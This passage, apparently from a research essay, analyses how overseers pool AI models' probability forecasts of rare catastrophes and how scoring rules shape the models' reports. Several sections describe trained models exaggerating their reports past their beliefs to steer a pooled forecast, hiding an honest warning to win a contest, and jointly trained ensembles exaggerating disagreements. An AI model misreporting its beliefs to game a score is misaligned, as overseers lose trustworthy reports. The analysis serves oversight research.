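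Noise gives an overseer good reason to distrust the highest of many forecasts. Suppose that on one question in 100 there is real evidence of a 2% risk, which one model always finds and its peers cannot see. On the other 99 the risk is 0.2%, but the model misreads something on 3% of them and reports 2% anyway. Out of 10,000 questions, the model reports 2% correctly on 100 and mistakenly on 297. Its warnings are right about a quarter of the time, so the best forecast after a warning is

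0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.2% = 0.65%.

In this case the linear pool shrinks the warning by the right amount. If the peers could also have seen the evidence, the warning should shrink further. For example, if each peer had a 50% chance of finding the evidence, the fact that none did brings the best forecast below 0.3%.

Now suppose that misreadings are negligible and the disagreement comes from private evidence. All four models start from a base rate of 0.2%, the frequency of such events. One of them finds a document that is about ten times more likely to exist if a catastrophe is coming than if not. This multiplies the odds by ten and raises that model's forecast to about 2%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses the same arithmetic for a disease that affects 0.1% of people, where a positive result ten times more likely among the sick raises a patient's probability of having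 the disease to about 1%. The other three models have not seen the document. Their 0.2% is only the base rate, so it contains no evidence against the warning. Someone who knew everything the four models knew would forecast about 2%, so shrinking the forecast to 0.65% discards good evidence.

The two cases produce the same four numbers, but the disagreement has a different source in each. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call one source measurement error and the other information diversity. A rule that uses only the numbers gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, an overseer would have to read the evidence behind the report or know how often the model's earlier warnings were right. Running the model again is easier and exposes random misreadings, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

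### Why averages are underconfident

When forecasters have private evidence, an average can be too low even if none of them is an outlier. Suppose a second model finds a different document, independent of the first and equally strong. Two models now report 2%. Together, the two documents multiply the odds by about 100, so the combined evidence supports a probability of about 17%, but no average of the four forecasts can exceed 2%.

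Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives a milder example. One doctor looks at a patient's scan and another at a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Anyone who had seen both results would be more confident than that, but every kind of mean gives 90%. Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Satopää proves that when calibrated forecasters disagree, a pooling rule that always lands strictly between their lowest and highest forecasts can never, in practice, use all the information in those forecasts. Krüger shows that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident by an amount that depends on how much the forecasts disagree.

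This happens because every forecast already includes the base rate, so averaging counts it several times. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that counts it once, for forecasters who estimate a risk by counting past cases. Suppose four models share a starting point equivalent to 1,000 cases with two catastrophes, a base rate of 0.2%, and each then examines 1,000 further cases of its own. One finds 38 catastrophes and reports (2 + 38)/2,000 = 2%. The other three find two each and report 0.2%. All the evidence together is 46 catastrophes in 5,000 cases, or 0.92%. The other models' evidence does weigh against the warning, so the combined forecast should be below 2%, but the average of 0.65% is too low. In practice, counts this uneven would make an overseer suspect that the models had examined different kinds of cases.

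The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which means moving the pooled forecast further in the direction it already points. How far to move it depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Similarly, if the two models that reported 2% had found the same document, the combined evidence would support 2%, not 17%. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that with enough shared evidence, the best forecast can be less extreme than the average. They note that AI models often share evidence because they pick up similar features from their training data.

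### Extremizing small probabilities

When a pooling rule makes forecasts of rare events more extreme, the starting point it moves them away from matters more than how far it moves them. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that this starting point should be the base rate, rather than the 50% that many methods use. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. They found that several earlier methods either assume a base rate of 50% or omit the base rate.

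Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, also extremize away from the base rate, which they call the prior. They look for rules that do reasonably well however the forecasters' evidence overlaps, provided that, roughly, each piece of evidence adds less when the others are already known. They measure how much a rule reduces squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction achievable with all the evidence. With four forecasters, choosing one at random guarantees 25% of the achievable reduction, averaging guarantees 41%, and extremizing the average guarantees 49%. The multiplier used to extremize the average approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows.

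Without their condition, no rule can guarantee anything. In their example, two forecasters each see one random bit, and an event happens if the bits differ. Both must report 50%, though the two bits together determine the answer. A catastrophe that needs two separate faults could have this structure if each model has evidence of only one fault, which alone is no reason for alarm.

With a multiplier of √3, the two ways of extremizing move the pooled forecast of 0.65% in opposite directions. If the base rate is 0.2%, extremizing away from it multiplies the gap of 0.45 percentage points by √3 and raises the forecast to 0.98%. Extremizing away from 50% multiplies the log-odds by √3 and lowers the forecast to about 0.016%. The two results differ by a factor of about 60, and the lower one is a twelfth of the lowest forecast that any of the four models gave. Extremizing away from 50% therefore turns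 one warning and three ordinary forecasts into near-certainty that the catastrophe won't happen.

Lowering a small forecast is sometimes correct. If the base rate were 1%, an average of 0.65% would be evidence of unusual safety, and extremizing away from the base rate would rightly lower it to about 0.39%. But an overseer worried about lone warnings is concerned with cases where the pooled forecast is above the base rate and far below 50%. In those cases, extremizing away from the base rate raises the forecast, while extremizing away from 50% lowers it.

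### How current AI ensembles pool

The study by Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic is a fuller version of the start-up's earlier search for the best combination of models. It used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Mantic's own fine-tuned model. The researchers allowed five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any model, and tried all 101 possible combinations, using a linear pool to combine the forecasts.

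Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made closely correlated forecasts, so adding one of them to another helped little. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro scored at most about 0.6 points higher than the better of the two alone, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but removing it from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the fine-tuned model and less than 0.1 for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its authors trust the ranking more than the exact figures.

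This is evidence for keeping models that disagree with the rest, but not for rare outcomes, because the researchers clipped every pooled forecast to between 5% and 95%. They did so to keep the log score finite, as some developers do in training. In a team of five forecasts with four at 0.2%, the fifth would have to exceed 24.2% to change the result. A model that could distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.2% risk would not improve its team's score by doing so. Aitchison and colleagues report that their conclusions were about the same without clipping, as one would expect on ordinary tournament questions.

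*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the investment firm Bridgewater's forecasting system in which ten agents built on the same language model research a question separately, and each gives a probability. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the choice of averaging rule made almost no difference to the Brier score, which was 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median, against 0.1182 for a single forecast. When only one agent gives a high probability, the results of these rules differ by a factor of two or three, which can't be seen in the average scores.

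Alur and colleagues also asked another language model to weigh up the forecasts. This scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean, and the model's reasoning showed that it paid too much attention to outliers. That supports shrinkage, at least when the forecasts are repeated runs of one system and many of the differences are noise. A third method scored 0.1125, better than both. A supervising agent identified what the ten forecasts disagreed about, ran new searches to settle it, and replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in the change. This is the most promising of the three methods for a lone warning, because it investigates whether the outlier found something or made a mistake. Its benefit depends on the search, since the system falls back on the mean if the supervisor cannot confirm the evidence.

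The last step is a correction called Platt scaling, which here multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3. Alur and colleagues took the number from Neyman and Roughgarden, who derived it for moving an average away from a known prior. But multiplying log-odds moves a forecast away from 50%. The correction is meant to offset language models' tendency to hedge. For example, one model was forecasting whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks, although its own estimate of how often such records fall implied a chance above 99% for any one week. The chance it gave of the record being broken was probably too high, and the correction would lower it.

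The correction improves the simple mean's average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with most of the benefit coming from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. But the formula treats a 2% forecast the same way whether it comes from hedging or evidence. ForecastBench does include questions about rare disasters, such as whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure failure before 2025, but mistakes on them barely change the average score. If the true risk is 2%, lowering the pooled forecast from 0.65% to 0.016% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0002. Even if one question in ten involved such a mistake, the average score would worsen by only about 1/300 of the correction's average benefit.

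An overseer can learn the weights from past questions instead of weighting every model equally. Douven put 254 questions from a prediction market to 15 language models. A neural network and a simpler logistic regression, both trained to combine the models' forecasts, beat the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and every individual model. However, the questions were mostly far from the tail, with an average market probability of 53% on the main set.

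Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out what the weight should be when an overseer already has a forecast g from a market or a crowd and a model offers a different forecast f. Under the Brier score, the best weight on the model is

−E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E means the average over questions. The model deserves weight only if its disagreements tend to correct the existing forecast's errors, and large disagreements are worth nothing in themselves. Applied to a model that sometimes reports 2% against a consensus of 0.2%, the formula gives a weight equal to the share of those warnings that are right: one quarter in the example with frequent misreadings, and one when every warning rests on real evidence.

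Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 resolved questions, using four language models without access to search. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet a weighted combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35%. On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance. Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved what they could add to it.

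Tiwari and colleagues also found that the models' learned weights were lower on market and crowd questions that had drawn more people or money. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. With those weights, pooling a 2% warning with a 0.2% consensus would give forecasts of about 0.56% and 0.25%. Low weights make sense where a busy market's price already reflects most of the information a model has, but they are based on performance on the average question. A model whose rare warnings are far more reliable than its everyday disagreements would get the same low weight for both, unless the overseer had enough resolved warnings to estimate a separate weight for them.

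## Training on the score of the pooled forecast

Suppose developers move the overseer's linear pool into training and grade the pooled forecast instead of the model's own report. Training can then teach the model to report a number higher than its honest estimate, so that the pool dilutes it to the right one. Without that adjustment, an honest report of 2% would still become 0.65%, a warning would improve the score less, and the model could lose its incentive to study catastrophes.

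### Reporting past the consensus

With the Brier score, a model with belief p expects to pay

(a − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is the earlier formula with the pooled forecast a in place of the report q, so the expected loss is lowest when the pooled forecast equals the belief. Setting wq + (1 − w)c equal to p and solving for the report gives

q* = (p − (1 − w)c)/w.

In the running example, the best report is (2% − 0.75 × 0.2%)/0.25 = 7.4%. *Compensation* means reporting a probability further from the consensus than one's belief so that the pooled forecast equals that belief. The log score and every other strictly proper score favour the same report, for the same reason.

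With a logarithmic pool, the model has to exaggerate much more. The evidence supports odds about ten times the peers' odds. With w = 1/4, the model has to report the peers' odds multiplied by the fourth power of that ratio, which is nearly 11,000. Its best report is then about 96%.

Knowledge of the tail is worth as much under either pool as when developers grade the model alone. Without the evidence, the model would report 0.2% like its peers, and the pooled forecast would be 0.2%. With the evidence, the model compensates for its peers' reports, and the pooled forecast is 2%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.000324 or the expected log score by 0.028. The value of searching for evidence is also the same, so the effort condition f × V > k doesn't change.

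The model doesn't have to calculate its best report. If one attempt at a question reports 2% and another reports 7.4%, the higher report has the better expected pooled score, by 0.00018, so on average training makes it more likely. But the model does need to estimate its peers' forecasts. If it cannot see c, its best report under the Brier score uses its expectation of c, and at w = 1/4 any error in that expectation shifts the report by three times as much. A model that expected its peers to report 1% would report 5%, and if they reported 0.2%, the pooled forecast would be 1.4% instead of 2%.

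### Where the intuition holds

A forecaster can compensate only if it is free to change its report, has enough weight in the pool, gets enough training to find the right number, and faces a pooling rule that responds to that number. If any of these conditions fails, the intuitive argument holds partly or fully.

**Honest reports.** Developers may separately train a model to state its real beliefs, or an overseer may reject models whose own reports are badly calibrated. If the model reports p, the pooled forecast misses the belief by (1 − w)(p − c), and the Brier value of knowing p falls to

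[1 − (1 − w)²] × (p − c)².

For w = 1/4 that is 44% of the original value. On the log score, the model keeps about 68% of the original value with the linear pool and 36% with the logarithmic pool. A warning therefore earns a smaller reward, consistent with the intuitive argument, but still earns some, and whether the model stops learning depends on how much effort learning takes. With the Brier score and the linear pool, the change matters only if that effort is equivalent to between 44% and 100% of the original reward, because knowledge that takes less effort is still worth acquiring and knowledge that takes more was not worth acquiring before the change.

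A model with a very small weight cannot raise the pooled forecast to 2%, even by reporting 100%. If the model's weight is w and the rest of the pool forecasts c, reporting 100% gives a pooled forecast of w + (1 − w)c. With c = 0.2%, a weight of 1% gives about 1.2%. Reaching 2% requires a weight of at least 1.8%, which in an equally weighted pool means no more than 55 members.

| Weight on the model | Best report, linear pool | Pooled forecast if the model is honest | Brier value kept if honest |
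|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 1.10% | 75% |
| 25% | 7.4% | 0.65% | 44% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.38% | 19% |
| 3% | 60.2% | 0.25% | 6% |
| 1% | 100%, which gives a pooled forecast of 1.2% | 0.22% | 2% |

Weights like these do occur. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the four models had a combined weight of 0.03 on the busiest quarter of the questions.

Even at w = 1%, a model that reports 100% keeps about 80% of the Brier value of its knowledge. But it makes the same report for every belief above 1.2%, so the reward gives it no reason to find out whether the risk is 2% or 20%. The same happens at w = 1/4 for beliefs above about 25%.

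The limit is tighter for a model with evidence that an alarm is false. If its peers forecast 2% and the evidence supports 0.2%, the formula gives a report of −5.2%, which is impossible. The lowest possible report, zero, only brings the pool down to 1.5%, which preserves 48% of the value of the model's information. When forecasts are near zero, a model can therefore raise a linear pool much further than it can lower it.

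The logarithmic pool has no such ceiling in theory, because log-odds have no upper limit. In practice, a model with a small weight would have to report an absurdly extreme probability, within about one in 24 million of certainty at w = 10%. If developers clip reports at 99.9%, as Turtel and colleagues did, the model needs a weight of at least about 18% to bring the logarithmic pool to 2%.

**Slow learning.** When the model's report is close to the consensus, a small change in the report moves the pooled forecast by only w times as much. The slope of the expected score, which determines how strongly training pushes the report, is therefore w times its usual size. At w = 1/4, the report starts moving at a quarter of the usual speed and has four times as far to go. If training adjusted the report directly in steps proportional to the slope, covering 90% of the distance would take 16 times as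 many steps.

The shrunken slope is mostly an engineering problem. Its random variation shrinks by the same factor, so the model doesn't need more resolved questions to learn which way to move, and developers can multiply the reward by 1/w. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts would also restore the speed of learning, but it would bring back the bias against rare events. The shrunken slope does more damage if another part of the reward conflicts with it. Ye and colleagues add a reward for correctly formatted output and assume that some model can earn all of it while also forecasting as well as possible, so the two rewards don't conflict. A penalty for long reasoning would conflict, and a model near the consensus might learn to shorten its reasoning before it discovered how much a large correction could increase its reward.

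With three peers at 0.2%, a fourth model cannot move the median or the trimmed mean, so it cannot compensate for their forecasts, and knowing about the catastrophe does not improve the score. In the earlier group of five, one model could raise the median from 0.2% to 0.3% and would keep 11% of the Brier value. A 5% floor on the linear pool also stops the model from moving the pooled forecast in the relevant range, because the pool stays at 5% until the model's report passes about 19%. The intuitive argument is correct for rules like these.

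### People paid for the crowd's accuracy

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, studied whether human forecasters compensate. In Peker's model, a group estimates an unknown quantity. Everyone sees the shared evidence, and some members, the experts, each also have private evidence. If everyone reports honestly, the simple average gives the shared evidence too much weight, just as it does a shared base rate. Peker pays everyone for the accuracy of the average instead of the accuracy of their own estimates.

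By the theorem, this payment has equilibria (sets of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in which the average weights all the evidence correctly. There are infinitely many, because members can split the reduction in weight on the shared evidence in different ways. In the most natural one, people without private evidence report honestly and the experts exaggerate their private evidence. For a single expert in a group of N, the best report is N times the expert's honest estimate minus N − 1 times the estimate from shared evidence. This is the compensation formula with w = 1/N.

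Peker then ran two online experiments, mainly with students living in the United States. Participants predicted the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin whose chance of heads was between 25% and 75%. In the first experiment, each of the 321 participants saw ten shared and ten private sample flips. A control group earned bonuses for individual accuracy. The others earned them for the accuracy of a crowd of 5, 10 or 30, and knew that all the other members were computer programs that copied the shared sample.

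Suppose the shared sample had six heads and the private sample seven. The honest estimate is 65. In a crowd of five, the other four programs report 60, so the best report is 5 × 65 − 4 × 60 = 85, which brings the average to 65.

Participants did exaggerate. Compared with the control group, whose average adjustment was close to zero, they moved their reports away from the shared sample by an average of 4.5 points in crowds of 5, 6.5 in crowds of 10 and 3.8 in crowds of 30. All three effects were statistically significant, but the differences between them were not. Excluding participants who had failed a comprehension question or found the instructions unclear raised the estimates slightly, to 4.7, 7.2 and 4.6.

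Most adjustments fell well short of the optimum, and only a few people compensated fully on every coin. This may be partly because reports had to lie between 0 and 100. In the two larger crowds, the best report was usually one of those limits, and the formula sometimes gave a value far beyond them. With a shared sample of 30% heads, a private sample of 60% and a crowd of ten, it gives 180. The limits are less of an obstacle for a rare catastrophe, because the consensus is near zero and there is room to report a much higher number. In the running example, a model in an equally weighted pool of ten needs to report only 18.2%.

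The second experiment replaced the programs with people. Each expert joined nine participants who saw only the shared flips and earned bonuses for their own accuracy. The experts now had to guess what the others would say. Their average adjustment relative to the control group was 3.4 points, which was still statistically significant. They also moved in the wrong direction, toward the shared sample, more often than the control group did. Peker suggests that human crowds were harder to predict or that the payment confused some people.

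These results show that people can partly compensate when someone explains the payment to them, but this is only indirect evidence about training. Peker's participants had to reason their way to exaggerating, and they got no feedback across the ten coins because Peker flipped the chosen coins only afterwards. A model in training gets thousands of graded attempts and could learn to exaggerate without any reasoning about the pool. But it would need graded questions on which the consensus was low and wrong, and those are scarce for catastrophes.

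### Trained systems

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model forecaster on the score of a forecast pooled with a fixed consensus. Ye et al. and Turtel et al. both score the model's own reported forecast, and Turtel et al. list training an ensemble's members together with their aggregator as future work. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) comes closer in one respect, because it rewards a language model according to forecasts that a reader makes from its text. In training, that reader is another neural network, and its forecast is not adjusted toward a group's view.

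Older work on text classifiers does combine a model with a fixed peer, but for a different purpose. Researchers wanted the model to stop relying on a misleading shortcut, so they trained it alongside a peer that used only the shortcut, then discarded the peer. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiplied the two models' probabilities and graded the product with the log score. This is a logarithmic pool that adds log-probabilities instead of averaging them.

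One of their tests shows compensation directly. The task had three possible answers, and the researchers planted a hint in each example that usually pointed to the right one. The peer saw only the hint, while the main model also saw a marker that revealed when the hint was random. In those cases, a sensible model would ignore the hint and give the hinted answer an average probability of 33%. The trained model gave it 22.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the model offsetting the peer's influence on the product. When the model could learn how much weight to give the peer on each example, it turned the peer off where the hint was random, and the average probability returned to 34.5%. A forecaster that could set w for each question would likewise have less need to exaggerate.

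In a related experiment, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (*Learning from others' mistakes*, 2020) used BERT, an early language model, as the main model and a much smaller network as the frozen peer. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the small network had learned to predict "yes" whenever the two shared many words. On test pairs built so that this shortcut fails, BERT's accuracy was 26.7% after ordinary training and 56.4% after training on the product. Its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

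Sanh and colleagues explain the improvement by the slope of the score. When the peer is confident and right, the product is already good and the main model learns little from the example. When the peer is confident and wrong, the main model gets a large update, even if its own answer was correct. The logarithmic pool with the log score has a similar effect in the running example. If the model reports 2%, a year without a catastrophe lowers its log-odds about 22 times less than if it were graded alone, while a year with a catastrophe raises them only about four times less, so catastrophe years have relatively more influence on training.

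That is the opposite of what the intuitive argument predicts, but it depends on having training examples on which the peer is wrong. Sanh and colleagues also planted an artificial hint in 20,000 training examples and varied how often it was right. As the hint approached perfect reliability, the product-trained model's accuracy dropped too, because few examples remained on which the peer was wrong. A consensus that is wrong only about catastrophes also leaves few such examples, because catastrophes are rare.

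Adjusting a machine's advice can also compensate for a human who discounts it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people two-choice questions, showed them advice with a stated confidence, and let them revise their answers. They did so only about half the time. The researchers modelled this behaviour and adjusted the advice's confidence to get the best score for the person's *final* answer. The adjusted advice was overconfident, and it made final answers more accurate. In a follow-up with British participants, accuracy rose by about five percentage points over two tasks.

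The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for an AI's, and the adjustment always moved it away from 50%. It would therefore have lowered a forecast of 2%. The experiment shows that scoring users' final forecasts can favour advice that misstates its confidence, but it doesn't show how to deliver warnings about rare events. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that such advice can mislead users and don't recommend using it in practice.

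### Prizes for the best forecast

Competitions that reward only the winner also encourage exaggeration, for a different reason. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 90% would let the first forecaster win if the event happens, an 80% chance by the same estimate. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described modelling the other entries as well as the games, then choosing the submission most likely to win a prize.

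*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* analyses contests to forecast a quantity, such as a sales figure, in which the closest forecast wins a prize. It finds that forecasters exaggerate their private information, which makes their average more accurate than an average of honest forecasts. Peker's second experiment included such a contest, with ten experts competing for £18. Experts did adjust their honest estimates, but almost as often toward the shared sample as away from it, and the average adjustment was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Peker had expected a weak effect in small groups, where ties are rare and forecasters have less reason to stand out.

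For a single rare event, a contest rewards a model for hiding its warning. If the model believes the chance of catastrophe is 2% and reports that while its peers report 0.2%, it gets the best score only if the catastrophe happens, a 2% chance. If it reports 0.1% instead, it wins whenever the catastrophe doesn't happen, a 98% chance. Even if the peers respond by all reporting zero, joining them in a four-way tie gives the model a 25% chance of the prize if the organisers break ties at random, still far better than the 2% chance from an honest warning. The warning would be the better choice only against about 50 or more forecasters. The model here exaggerates toward the likelier outcome, whereas compensation moves its report away from the consensus. The two coincide only when the model's private evidence makes the likelier outcome even more likely.

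### Paying for marginal contribution

An overseer may prefer to reward a model for how much it improves the group's forecast. Writing S for a proper score on which higher is better, the marginal contribution is

S(a, y) − S(c, y).

A model that repeats the consensus earns zero, and one that corrects it earns more than zero on average. With c fixed, this gives the model the same incentive to discover a neglected catastrophe as the pooled score alone, because its report doesn't affect the second term. The best report is still 7.4%, and knowing about the catastrophe is still worth 0.000324 on the Brier score. Witkowski and colleagues rely on the same principle when they note that adding or subtracting a function of other people's reports and the outcome doesn't change a forecaster's incentives.

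Rewarding a model for its marginal contribution instead of the pooled score can change the noise in training. Under the Brier score, a compensating model's pooled reward differs by 0.96 between a year with a catastrophe and a year without one. Its marginal contribution differs by only 0.036, because most of the variation comes from the outcome, which also affects the consensus's score. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove more generally that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on an agent's own output preserves the average direction of training, so the only possible benefit is less noise. They tested this on small language models solving school mathematics problems, with a router choosing one of the candidate answers. With nine agents, the models learned faster from a marginal-contribution reward than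 when every agent received the group's reward.

A forecaster trained as in the earlier examples wouldn't get even that benefit. Its eight attempts at a question share the same outcome and consensus, so S(c, y) is the same for all eight, and subtracting the group's mean score removes it anyway.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market's. Repeating the market price again earns zero, but the benchmark grades the agent's own report, so an agent that believes the probability is 2% does best by reporting 2%. The two formulas are similar and both reward beating the consensus, but only the one that grades the pooled forecast rewards exaggeration.

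This helps to explain a difficulty in markets where companies sell forecasts. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, observe that when sellers are paid for their contribution to the combined forecast, it is often hard to encourage truthful reporting and also keep total payments equal to the money available. Their market therefore pays sellers for how accurate their forecasts are relative to the others. Developers training a model don't have to balance a budget, but they still have to choose between training it to report honestly and training it to report whatever makes the pooled forecast accurate.

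### What compensation does to individual reports

When compensation works, the pooled forecast is better than it would be with honest reports. The ministry that acts at 1% sees 2% instead of 0.65% and takes precautions. The cost is that the model's own report no longer states its belief. The gap between the two is

q* − p = ((1 − w)/w)(p − c).

Whenever w is below one half, the model's report is further from its belief than the consensus is. At w = 1/4 it is three times as far away, so the 7.4% report, scored on its own, has nine times the excess Brier loss of the 0.2% consensus it corrects. An overseer who checked each model's record separately could therefore discard the only model that had found the danger. At the same weight, an error of one percentage point in the model's risk estimate becomes an error of four percentage points in its report.

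Keeping the individual reports and looking at the highest was a sensible safeguard when developers graded each model alone. When they grade the pooled forecast, it can cause a false alarm, because a report of 7.4% might come from an honest model that believes 7.4% or from a compensating model that believes 2%. If the overseer knows that the model compensates fully, they can read the pooled forecast as the model's belief, but only if the model's weight in the pool and the consensus are the same as in training. The problem is worse when the peers are also learning. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that networks trained together exaggerate their disagreements even when they have learned much the same thing.

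Grading the model's report as well as the pooled forecast would limit the exaggeration. If the training loss is the sum of the two Brier scores, the best report in the running example is 2.3%, which is nearly honest, but the pooled forecast is then about 0.73%, back below the ministry's threshold. While w stays at one quarter, no setting of the reward gives both an honest report and an undiluted pool, so an overseer who wants both has to give the report more weight.

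An overseer may naturally respond to an alarming report by giving it less weight. Suppose the overseer sees a report of 7.4%, decides that the model tends to exaggerate, and halves its weight to 1/8. The pooled forecast drops to 1.1%. If developers then continue training with the new weight, the model's best report rises to 14.6%, which looks like further exaggeration. Halving the weight twice more raises the best report to 29% and then 58%. After the next halving, to 1/64, even a report of 100% produces a pooled forecast of only about 1.8%, so the model's best report is 100% whether its estimate of the risk is 2% or 90%.

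## Penalties for departing from the consensus

An overseer worried about exaggerated reports could go back to scoring the model's own forecast and add a penalty for its distance from the consensus. The penalty stops the exaggeration, but it also lowers the reward for finding a neglected risk. The model can't regain that reward by reporting a higher number, as it could under a pooled score, because a higher number increases the penalty.

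### What a warning costs

With the Brier score and a squared penalty of strength λ, a model with belief p expects to pay

(q − p)² + λ(q − c)² + p(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest when its slope with respect to q is zero, which gives

q* = (p + λc)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the best report in the running example is (2% + 3 × 0.2%)/4 = 0.65%. The linear pool gave the same figure when the model had a weight of one quarter, but the overseer did the averaging in that case. With the penalty, the model learns to report 0.65% itself.

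A model that never found the evidence would report 0.2% and pay no penalty. If the risk is really 2%, its expected loss is (p − c)² above the unavoidable p(1 − p). A model that found the evidence and reports q* still pays λ/(1 + λ) of that amount, partly in lost accuracy and partly in penalty. The value of tail knowledge is therefore

(p − c)²/(1 + λ),

which for λ = 3 is 0.000081, a quarter of the original value. Searching for evidence loses value in the same proportion, so the effort condition becomes f × V > (1 + λ)k.

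A model that reports its actual estimate of 2% loses no accuracy but incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.018² = 0.000972, three times the expected loss from repeating the consensus. Whenever λ is above 1, repeating the consensus gives a lower expected loss than reporting the estimate. The 7.4% report that was best under the pooled score would have an expected loss 57 times that of repeating the consensus.

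| Penalty strength λ | Best report | Value kept under the penalty | Value kept by an honest model in an equally diluting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.55% | 75% | 94% |
| 1 | 1.10% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.65% | 25% | 44% |
| 9 | 0.38% | 10% | 19% |

The penalty reduces the value of all knowledge by the same factor, whether about catastrophes or elections. If the model's only alternative is to learn about other questions with the same penalty, its priorities don't change. They change when something outside the forecasting score discourages learning, such as a separate penalty for long reasoning, or when developers set a higher λ for some questions than for others.

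An overseer who knows λ and c can also calculate the model's own estimate from its report, since 4 × 0.65% − 3 × 0.2% = 2%. This works only if the model did the research and training brought its report close to q*.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest adding a similar penalty to a reward based on outcomes. The penalty is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the model's forecasts and market prices, and its size depends on which of the two is treated as correct. With the log score and λ = 3, the best report in the running example is 0.65% if the market's forecast is treated as correct and 0.52% if the model's is. These reports keep 45% and 38%, respectively, of the log-score value of the model's knowledge.

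### Labels mixed from outcomes and consensus

Developers can get the same result without a penalty by training on a mixed label,

(y + λc)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 3 and a consensus of 0.2%, the mixed label is 25.15% if the catastrophe happens and 0.15% if it does not. When the true risk is 2%, these labels average 0.65%, so that is the best report. The penalised loss equals (1 + λ) times the squared distance between the report and the mixed label, plus a term that does not depend on the report. The penalty and the mixed label therefore push the report in the same direction on every question, whatever the outcome, and not only on average.

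The factor of 1 + λ matters if the reward has other terms. Developers who simply replace the outcome with the mixed label omit this factor, which reduces the value of tail knowledge to 1/(1 + λ)² of the original, or one-sixteenth when λ = 3. Relative to that value, a fixed penalty for long reasoning would then be four times as large as under the explicit consensus penalty.

Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier scheme, by Halawi and colleagues (2024), that counts a forecast as correct if it lies within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% is correct. If the market price for a catastrophe is 0.2%, a forecast of 2% is correct only if the catastrophe happens. If the ends of the range count, a forecast of exactly 0.2% is correct either way, so the rule gives a forecaster no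 reason to depart from the market.

The argument for using the consensus is that single outcomes are noisy. Levy (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One small model trained on the true answers. Another trained on random labels of 0 or 100, with the true answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. A third was rewarded only for formatting. In one run, the model with random labels did nearly as well as the one with true answers, but in another its performance was closer to that of the model rewarded only for formatting. For real events, Levy used market prices as the target and measured success by closeness to those prices, so this test cannot show whether a model forecasts better than the market.

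Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias to reduce variance. For rare events, the variance can be the larger problem. If the true risk is 2% and the consensus is 0.2%, an estimate based only on how often such events happened has a larger expected squared error than the consensus until there are about 60 similar questions. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend market prices where similar events are scarce and outcomes where they are plentiful. Under that rule, developers would rely on the consensus most for catastrophes, where there have been the fewest outcomes to correct it.

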